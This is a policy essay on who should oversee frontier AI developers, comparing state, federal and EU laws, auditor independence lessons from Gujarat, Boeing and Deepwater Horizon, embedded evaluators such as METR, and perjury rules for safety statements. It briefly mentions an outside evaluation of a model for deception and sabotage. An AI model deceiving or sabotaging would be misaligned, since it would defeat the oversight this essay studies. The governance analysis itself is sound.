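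The agency's regulations needed the enlarged board's approval. The new seats added expertise in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also diluted the industry's influence, because the AI industry and the open-source community kept their two reserved seats while the board grew from five seats to nine.

However, no one inherited the division's duty to review the yearly filings and advise the attorney general about them. The Government Operations Agency, which mostly deals with matters such as state purchasing, personnel and tax collection, would have written rules based on the redacted documents that developers published. The attorney general could have requested the unredacted versions but would have had no specialist office to explain them. Separating the rule-maker from the prosecutor is defensible, but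 leaving both without expert advice on the filings is much harder to justify.

Anthropic's objection that the division had no experience building frontier models is weak, because it applies at least as well to the attorney general, the Government Operations Agency and California's judges. One of them would have judged developers' work under any version of the bill, and a specialist office would at least have learned from doing it every year.

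Anthropic's objection to the vague mandate is better. The April text required the division to issue guidance "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks," and that requirement had no obvious limit. The problem was mostly resolved before the division was removed, because the text had already been changed so that developers only had to consider the guidance.

Elected politicians would have chosen the board, and its power to decide which models the law covered was narrow. Opponents could also object that the board's members would be unelected, but unelected officials also set limits on pesticides and air pollution, subject to public comment and court review. It's hard to see why setting computing thresholds would need stronger safeguards.

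The argument for the division is that an attorney general has many lawyers and few engineers. A lawyer can see that a promised test is missing from a report, but it takes an engineer to notice that a developer ran the test in a way its model was bound to pass, for example by asking about pathogens without first trying the usual tricks for getting around a model's refusals. An attorney general can hire consultants once there is a case, but someone has to spot the case first. Neither side had much evidence on whether the division could have recruited engineers on state salaries.

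### Where the later laws put the jobs

New York made the opposite change to California's. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version instead sends safety reports to DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

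| Law or proposal | Public body | Its jobs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| SB 53, California | Department of Technology | Recommends changes to the law's definitions |
| SB 53, California | Attorney general | Investigates and sues |
| RAISE Act, New York | DIGIT | Registers developers, receives reports, makes rules, penalizes registration breaches |
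| RAISE Act, New York | Attorney general | Investigates and sues over other breaches |
| SB 315, Illinois | Emergency management agency | Receives incident reports |
| SB 315, Illinois | Attorney general | Sues |
| Main federal bills of 2026 | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Oversees evaluations |
| Main federal bills of 2026 | Federal government | Can block dangerous models |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Receives incident reports, evaluates models, investigates |
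| EU AI Act | European Commission | Changes thresholds, restricts models, imposes fines |

California spreads oversight most widely. The law firm ZwillGen notes that large developers send their assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. A different department advises on thresholds but can only make recommendations. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these as guidance to the legislature, which would have to pass another law to adopt them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the act for having no dedicated regulator or binding regulatory authority.

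The lack of a rule-maker matters less than it may seem, because developers write their own frameworks and the attorney general can hold them to what they wrote. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends required transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

Even a transparency law leaves questions open. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list several that California still faced in November, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. If no office can settle such questions by rule, courts have to settle them one lawsuit at a time, and there may not be many lawsuits because fines are at most $1 million per violation.

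Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can warn people and call the attorney general, but it also has no power to end an emergency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law would have to give experts both the task of planning for a catastrophe and the legal authority to respond to one. The office may also learn of an incident late, since developers generally have 15 days to report one in California, compared with 72 hours in New York.

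New York's Department of Financial Services has some relevant experience for overseeing AI safety, though it seems an odd choice. It supervises banks and insurers, charges them for the cost of supervision, and routinely handles confidential business information. Narayan suggests that New York could use an existing platform for financial regulators to share AI safety reports securely with other states. That would mainly help states without reporting laws of their own.

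IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the office's rule-making power as covering whatever the act needs. That power probably doesn't extend to changing the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the legislature wrote that number into the statute. Instead, the office has to recommend changes to the legislature in its yearly report, starting in January 2028. It may have more discretion over the registration form. The act lists some basic contents, such as the company's owners and contact people, but also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office." The office could try to ask for a lot under that phrase, though a developer could reply that the list shows what the legislature intended.

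New York's arrangement, as written, looks like the best of the state ones. The people who read the reports can also write the rules, and a separately elected official brings the serious cases. It would be better still if urgent reports went first to an emergency center required to pass them on within the hour.

Europe's threshold is more flexible. General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, are presumed to fall under the strictest duties. The Commission can change that number and, as Third Way notes, can also designate individual models below it. A similar power would address Newsom's objection about small, specialized models better than anything in SB 1047 did, because the state could cover the few dangerous ones without burdening every small developer. A company can't always predict designation, so its duties should begin only after it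 receives notice.

These powers do not guarantee that the AI Office hears about incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes two incidents involving OpenAI. The company did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report may be part of the reason. A drafter who wants a well-informed overseer should put at least as much effort into defining an incident as into choosing the office.

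The federal proposals differ on how much power the expert body should have. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate models but could not block them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the effectiveness of these evaluations would depend on the center's staffing. An understaffed center might run only superficial tests, and even after a good evaluation, someone else would have to act on the results.

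Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would make the government the main examiner. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the regulator would also receive confidential filings and supervise accredited private verifiers, eventually assigning one to each area of risk. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that the government must keep the authority to act when the private verifiers fail.

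None of these bodies would replace the regulators of hospitals, banks or power stations. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models. A hospital regulator is better placed to see what a model does in a hospital. But testing whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon takes place before the model has any customers, so it doesn't yet fall to any particular industry's regulator.

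### Progress by late 2026

New York's office started late. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, almost six months after signing the amended act and 102 days before the act takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). His background suits the immediate work of setting up registration and reporting, but the office will also need engineers. It opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

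A week later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own unit, ASSET, to enforce the act. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) places it in her office's Economic Justice Division. Hiring was still under way when she announced it. StateScoop reports that the unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and suicidal users, children's safety, and intimate images, and give technical help to other investigators. It will therefore have to divide its attention between frontier models and problems that already have victims. New York also now has two new offices looking for the same scarce kind of employee.

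California's law has been in force since January 2026, but in November much of how it would work in practice was still undecided. The state had at least begun to hire people who know the field. In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a system for independent audits.

State governments have struggled to staff even the oversight of their own AI use. In a November survey by the national association of state chief information officers, cited by StateScoop, 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge. An office that supervises AI developers needs rarer skills, so it will probably have more trouble hiring.

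The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024. That would be a much larger staff than New York's, but only one of the AI Office's five original units dealt with AI safety. The others did work such as promoting innovation. The new federal regulator has so far only been proposed in bills.

Federal opposition may make state hiring harder too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge under President Trump's order on state AI laws. A specialist with a well-paid job has reason to hesitate before joining an office that might lose most of its powers in court.

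Some of New York's rush was avoidable. A law can let the office start hiring a year before developers' duties begin. It can fund that year from the state budget, since a levy on registered developers raises no money until developers register.

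## Keeping the monitor independent of the company it checks

An oversight office with only a few engineers has to rely on others to examine frontier models, and most qualified people work for the developers or want their business. A monitor can lose its independence if it also promotes the industry, delegates its checks to the company's own staff, or is chosen and paid by the company. Official inquiries into nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation describe the first two problems in detail. The best evidence on the third comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, which also tested a remedy.

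### Regulators with a reason to promote the industry

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. An official who found a serious fault in a reactor design therefore created a problem for the commission's own program. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the commission's safety rules. Congress split the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975.

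The split helped less than its supporters hoped. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the new regulator. This isn't very surprising, since the old commission's regulatory staff had moved to the new one and brought their habits with them.

The Minerals Management Service had a financial version of the same conflict. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them for the Treasury, and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission on the spill reported in 2011 that the agency had always had a built-in incentive to promote drilling, and that its oversight had not kept up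 as companies moved into deeper and riskier water. An Interior Department review counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The department's inspector general found that one inspector had checked a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there.

The Interior Department split the agency into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue, but all three still answered to the same secretary. The national commission had wanted more, including a safety chief with a fixed term.

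This problem carries over to AI in a weaker form, since no AI safety office is funded by royalties from the models it checks. But the Commerce Department, where the main federal bills would put the regulator, exists largely to help American business, and California's budget depends heavily on income tax from people who work in technology. SB 1047 also had a small conflict, because the agency that would have written the rules for auditors would also have hosted the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to foster AI research and innovation. That seems harmless compared with selling oil leases. A drafter should still prevent anyone whose success is measured by the industry's growth from controlling the safety office's budget and promotions, and shouldn't expect renaming an agency to do much by itself.

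### Checks by the company's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and, after a change in 2009, also appointed and managed them. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

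The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. The committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

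Delegation failed here mainly because bad news stayed inside the company. The employees who knew it depended for their salaries and careers on managers with a delivery date to meet. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf and made it an offense for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with them. Congress didn't abolish delegation, which would have required the FAA to hire many more engineers.

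This history applies rather well to AI, though in one respect AI starts from a worse position. The FAA wrote the safety standards that Boeing's employees applied, but under most AI safety laws the company writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether the model passed. The state has in effect delegated nearly everything from the beginning. An engineer who notices that someone has skipped the bioweapon test is in much the same position as the Boeing representatives.

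SB 1047 and the Illinois act both require auditors to assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power inside the company. The auditor could do this cheaply by running the survey that Boeing ran, anonymously, and publishing the percentages. A board would find it hard to ignore a result like 39 percent.

### What auditors do when the company pays them

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the state certified the auditors and reviewed them every two years. Nobody could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate.

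Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new system changed four things:

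- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

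Near the end of the second year, engineers also made back-checks at a sample of the ordinary factories, without warning the auditors. They found about 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, while auditors had reported about 85 percent. The false reports tended to fall just under the limit. For particles in smoke, auditors placed 73 percent of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

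Under the new system, the gap between reported and real compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories in the new one. So these firms already knew how to measure pollution, and the improvement didn't come from better auditors signing up.

The factories also became cleaner. The researchers measured pollution directly about six months after the last audits, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that the four economists belong to, reports a 28 percent fall. Most of it came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very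 dirty plants in the comparison group, since capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts it roughly in half.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the penalties. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases. When a factory exceeded it by less than 50 percent, the regulator did so in under 10 percent. Factories responded to honest audits by cutting pollution when a high reading was likely to bring a serious penalty. An AI developer that expects a $1 million fine for skipping a $20 million test has as little reason to respond to an honest audit as a factory slightly over the limit.

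The experiment has important limits. It tested the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. In each year about three factories in ten filed no report, and about two in ten filed none in either year. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

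Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random so that officials can't influence the choice. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study, it helped that industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed the old system was not working. AI developers have not yet had a similar experience with a failing system, so a legislature that wants this arrangement will probably have to impose it before any scandal has convinced people it is needed.

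### How much of the remedy would work for AI

A pollution reading is either right or wrong, and a second engineer can check it a week later. Some findings in a frontier AI audit can be checked the same way, such as whether the company ran the test it promised on the version it released, before the release. Whether its safeguards are adequate is closer to an opinion, and two honest auditors may well disagree. A law could therefore tie an auditor's pay or license to accuracy on the factual findings, but doing the same for the opinions would mostly teach auditors to guess the opinions of whoever checks their work.

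Frontier AI is also a much smaller field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while frontier AI may have eight large developers and only a few auditors able to audit them. Repeating one audit in five would mean repeating one or two a year. Rechecking part of every audit would be better. Suppose a report contains 50 factual findings and the state rechecks 10 of them at random. If one finding is false, the state has a 20 percent chance of catching it. If five are false, it has a 69 percent chance of catching at least one.

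Random assignment is still worthwhile with only three or four auditors, because its purpose is to stop the company from choosing its own. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work, where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, and three years might suit an AI company. They also expect auditors in a concentrated market to protect their reputations more carefully, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulators watching. The record of the big accounting firms and credit rating agencies supports this view.

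### The audit duty in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 2026 to cover all the bill's safety duties, including the duty of reasonable care. The final text, as reproduced by Plural Policy, would have given the auditor access to unredacted documents and required it to list any breaches it found.

The bill itself contained almost nothing about independence. It didn't forbid auditors from owning shares in a client or accepting a fee that depended on the result. It left both to binding rules that the Government Operations Agency had to issue by January 2027. The first year of audits would therefore have relied on "best practices for auditors", though the field had hardly any. After that, the agency could have banned financial ties and probably required rotation. It's less clear that it could have assigned the auditors, because the bill required the developer to hire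 one.

The penalty clause mistakenly cites paragraph (6) instead of paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentation. The error is less damaging than it looks, because the clause also covers an auditor who "intentionally or with reckless disregard" violates any other paragraph, and someone who knowingly misstates a material fact surely does so intentionally. A lying auditor could therefore still have owed a penalty. The reference to paragraph (6) has no effect, since that paragraph imposes no duty on auditors.

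The audit provisions contain a second mistake of the same kind. Paragraph (2) requires auditors to follow rules issued under subdivision (d) of a section of the Government Code, but that subdivision covers the computing thresholds. The rules for auditors are in subdivision (e). A judge would most likely have read both references as the legislature meant them. Anyone borrowing the text should describe each duty in words as well as by number, so that a late renumbering can't change the meaning.

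The uncertainty about the size of the auditor's penalty matters more than either slip. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the client for five more years. If reporting the skipped bioweapon test would halve the chance of keeping the client, honesty costs the auditor $1.25 million on average. A $10 million penalty outweighs that loss if the chance of having to pay is above 12.5 percent. If a court decided that the $50,000 limit for a first violation applied, the penalty would be smaller than the loss even if the state caught every lie. Auditors also benefit from a reputation for honesty, but in Gujarat a reputation for leniency was good for business.

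### The Illinois audit and the industry's objections

Illinois is the only American state that has enacted an audit duty for frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will be checking new frameworks. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first report. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins.

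The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which work well for company accounts but barely exist for AI safety.

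A ban on fees that depend on results prevents only a crude form of influence over auditors. A company can still pay the full fee and hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which is the ordinary form of the problem. The act does not require auditor rotation, state approval of auditors or rechecking of audits. In some ways it has fewer safeguards than Gujarat had before the experiment, when the state certified auditors and limited how long they could serve a client.

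The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are sensible for files that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't keep notes will have trouble defending a critical finding later. A drafter could let the auditor leave its notes at the company in a sealed file that the attorney general could open.

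The final report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also gets the redacted copy. The attorney general can request access to the report, but only "with redactions," whereas SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the full text. The act also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that someone involved in the drafting expected the state to have them. The attorney general may be able to demand the full text in an investigation, but first needs a reason to investigate, and the redacted passages might contain that reason.

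A developer that fails to have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The act has no penalty for auditors. Its ban on false statements covers developers, so an auditor that lies would have to worry about fraud law, its contract and its reputation.

| | Gujarat reform | SB 1047 as passed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | The developer | The developer |
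| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The developer |
| Rules on financial ties | The draw removes most of them | Left to regulations | Shared interests and result-based fees banned |
| Who rechecks the work | Independent engineers, 20 percent of readings | Nobody, unless regulations required it | Nobody |
| What a dishonest auditor risks | Lower pay and loss of certificate | A fine of uncertain size | Nothing under the act |
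| What the state sees | The full report | The full report on request | The redacted report |

The audit is still a large improvement on the laws of California and New York, which require no audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Even a timid auditor may hesitate to sign a report that hides a skipped bioweapon test, since skipping a test is a plain fact. I expect timid auditors to be least useful where the company's conduct is open to interpretation, because they can always call a deviation immaterial.

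Before passing the audit provisions, the legislature amended them in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The act may face a federal challenge, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the audit makes it more vulnerable to one than the other two state laws. A developer can instead comply by following a federal regime, but only if that regime includes equivalent audits.

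In an earlier California dispute over compulsory AI audits, the technology industry objected to AB 1405, a 2025 bill that would have created a public register of AI auditors for any audit that state law required. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records opposition from TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, which argued with its allies that the bill's protection for whistleblowers at audit firms duplicated existing law and might confuse workers. The Business Software Alliance objected more broadly that AI auditing was immature, with no comprehensive standards, no solid rules for auditors' professional conduct and too few resources.

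The alliance was right about the standards in 2025, which is a good reason to begin with audits of plain facts. Its complaint about professional conduct is odder, since the bill would have supplied some of the missing rules. It would have barred auditors from knowingly making material misstatements, from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Illinois has no such waiting period, but it should. A rule against owning shares in the company would not have covered the inspector who was negotiating for a job on the oil platforms he inspected, because he owned none.

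### Licensed auditors in the federal draft

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would add a public check on the auditors. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), the Commerce Department's testing center would license independent organizations to audit the development of large models, and a third party would have to assess a model before it reached the market. Dunne considers this more demanding than the European Union's AI Act, which lets many manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The comparison is less exact for frontier models, which fall under separate European rules for general-purpose AI. The code of practice for those rules asks companies to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models unless they can't find qualified ones.

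Licensing would let the state revoke a dishonest auditor's license, an option Illinois lacks. But auditors in Gujarat also held state certificates that could be revoked, and they still falsely reported compliance in more than a quarter of readings because the regulator seldom had the evidence to punish anyone. The same thing might happen in Washington if developers could choose among licensed auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would make the threat of losing a license serious.

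The center would also be in an awkward position, because under the draft it would decide who may examine developers whose voluntary cooperation it has so far depended on. It would need to be willing to annoy those companies. Because the draft would override other state laws, a weak federal audit could replace the Illinois one.

A better design would have the oversight office keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each large developer for three years, and pay the auditors from the levy on developers. If each audit cost $2 million a year, eight developers would pay $16 million, and spending another tenth on rechecks would bring the total to $17.6 million. That is less than the $20 million one company might save by skipping a single test. Developers could reasonably object to an auditor with ties to a rival, so each could be allowed to veto one or two, giving reasons.

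### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators argued about audits, two developers voluntarily gave outsiders access. The most important of these outsiders is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR stated in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability." Its access has grown a great deal since then.

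In 2025, for a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential information could appear in the public one. This approval gives the company under examination considerable power over the public report, even if it uses that power with restraint.

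OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4. Before the new arrangement, OpenAI said that each tester used its own methods to examine early versions of a model for a particular capability or risk. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one such assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, which looked for deception and sabotage. Testers like these learn a lot about the model they receive but much less about how the company makes decisions.

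The arrangements of late 2026 go further. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

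METR's first results at Anthropic show the value and limits of this access. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A monitor that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, and they can't tell whether Anthropic redacted only what it needed to or also what it preferred to hide. Giving a public office an unredacted copy would solve much of this problem without helping any competitor.

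METR has largely avoided the financial side of the Gujarat problem. It relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it depends on the companies for access, which may be as valuable to a research group as fees are to an accountant. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended its arrangement, no state or federal law would require it to let the assessors back in.

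Comparing AI assessors to bank examiners is generous, because a bank can't send its examiners home, and they can demand documents and report to an agency with power over the bank. Even so, examiners sometimes become too close to the people they watch. David Beim, a Columbia professor whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked to review its supervision after the 2008 crisis, found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. AI assessors who share an office and many friends with the developers' safety teams face at least as much risk of this, and some may hope to join those teams one day. Rotating assessors every couple of years would help, though some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

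A legislature could make these arrangements more durable without taking them over. It could forbid contracts that stop an assessor from reporting a breach to the attorney general, and require a developer that removes an assessor to tell the state why. SB 1047 usefully extended whistleblower protections to contractors and even "unpaid advisors" who helped to assess the risk of critical harm, a group that would probably have included METR's staff. The Illinois act protects only employees, so an embedded assessor who reports that the bioweapon test never took place may have less legal protection than an employee who reports the same thing.

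## Wording a safety statement under penalty of perjury

Auditors, assessors and state offices depend on what a developer tells them. A law can make those statements more reliable by requiring a named officer to sign them under penalty of perjury. This is a serious threat to an officer who lies about whether a test took place, but a weak one to an officer whose forecast is too optimistic. Lying in an official document can be a crime even without the words "under penalty of perjury", so they add less than most people assume.

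### What prosecutors have to prove

According to Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, prosecutors who bring a perjury case over a signed document must show that the signer:

- knowingly signed under penalty of perjury, where state law permits such a declaration
- stated something as true while knowing it was false
- intended to state a falsehood
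- delivered the document to someone else, meaning it to pass as true

The false information must also be material, meaning important enough to matter, though the signer need not have realized that it was. California Penal Code § 126 sets the sentence for perjury at two, three or four years.

A signer who honestly believed the statement isn't guilty, however wrong it was. But under section 125 of the code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* reproduces, flatly asserting something without knowing whether it is true is equivalent to asserting something one knows is false. The California Courts of Appeal (1959) applied this rule to a witness who said he had relied on what was written on a prescription form. The judges thought he had at the very least spoken recklessly about something he didn't know, which might well be perjury. So a chief technology officer who believes the bioweapon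 test took place because the head of testing said so has a good defense, but one who signs with no idea whether it took place may not.

Prosecutors also need more than one witness's word. If an engineer testifies that she told the officer about the skipped test, prosecutors need other evidence to support her, such as an email or a gap in the test logs. This makes lies about recorded events much easier to prosecute than lies about what somebody thought.

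The statute should define "material." Under the usual definition, information is material if it would probably have influenced the outcome of a proceeding, but the Judicial Council warns judges not to use that definition for required disclosure forms. In *People v. Hedgecock*, a 1990 case about a mayor's financial disclosures, the California Supreme Court instead asked whether a reasonable person would have considered the error or omission important in judging possible bias. For AI, information could be material if a reasonable official would consider it important in deciding whether to investigate or restrict a model.

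Federal perjury is similar but carries up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service (2007) notes that the general federal statute covers official proceedings both in and out of court. Under the U.S. Code's *Perjury generally* section, a signer commits perjury by willfully stating something material "which he does not believe to be true." This wording fits a false opinion better than California's, because prosecutors can more easily prove that an officer didn't believe a forecast than that the officer knew it was false.

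In both systems, a misleading statement may not count as perjury if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, and didn't mention his own in Geneva. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have asked a better question. California's high court took the same approach a year later in *In re Rosoto*. The questions on a safety form need to be precise because no lawyer will be there to follow up on an evasive answer.

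The US Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, that an opinion can be false if the person who gives it doesn't hold it, but that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out wrong. That was a civil case under a different law, but the distinction applies well to safety statements. An officer who writes that a model is safe but privately tells a colleague that it will get people killed has lied, while one who sincerely underestimates the danger has not.

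### What the same lie costs without an oath

Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime even if the statement isn't sworn. The maximum sentence under section 1001 of the U.S. Code is five years, the same as for perjury, or eight in cases that involve terrorism. The section also covers using a "trick, scheme, or device" to conceal a material fact. The law firm MoloLamken notes in *Is It a Crime To Lie to the Government* that the liar isn't entitled to a warning about criminal penalties. A perjury warning still helps prosecutors, because someone who signed beneath one can't easily claim not to have known that lying was unlawful.

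California has no single crime as broad as section 1001, but an old statute, section 115 of its Penal Code, comes close. It makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. Courts once limited the word to documents such as property deeds. In *People v. Powers* (Sepulveda, 2004), prosecutors accused the owner of a charter fishing boat of filing false reports of his passengers' catch. A state appeals court held that the reports were instruments, even though they were confidential, because the law required them and officials relied on them to set fishing limits.

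A safety statement that a statute requires would probably qualify too. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1945. Procuring Filing of False Document or Offering False Document* (2025) repeats the court's test. The falsehood must concern a material fact, and either the law must require or permit the government to act on the information, or the information must affect other people's rights or duties. The attorney general uses the safety statement to decide whom to investigate, and that should be enough. A defense lawyer could still argue that merely receiving a statement isn't relying on it in the way that fishery managers rely on catch reports.

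| Crime | Oath or perjury declaration needed? | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury, California | Yes | 4 years |
| Filing a false document, California | No | 3 years |
| Lying in a department head's investigation, California | No | 1 year |
| Perjury, federal | Yes | 5 years |
| False statement to the government, federal | No | 5 years, or 8 in terrorism cases |

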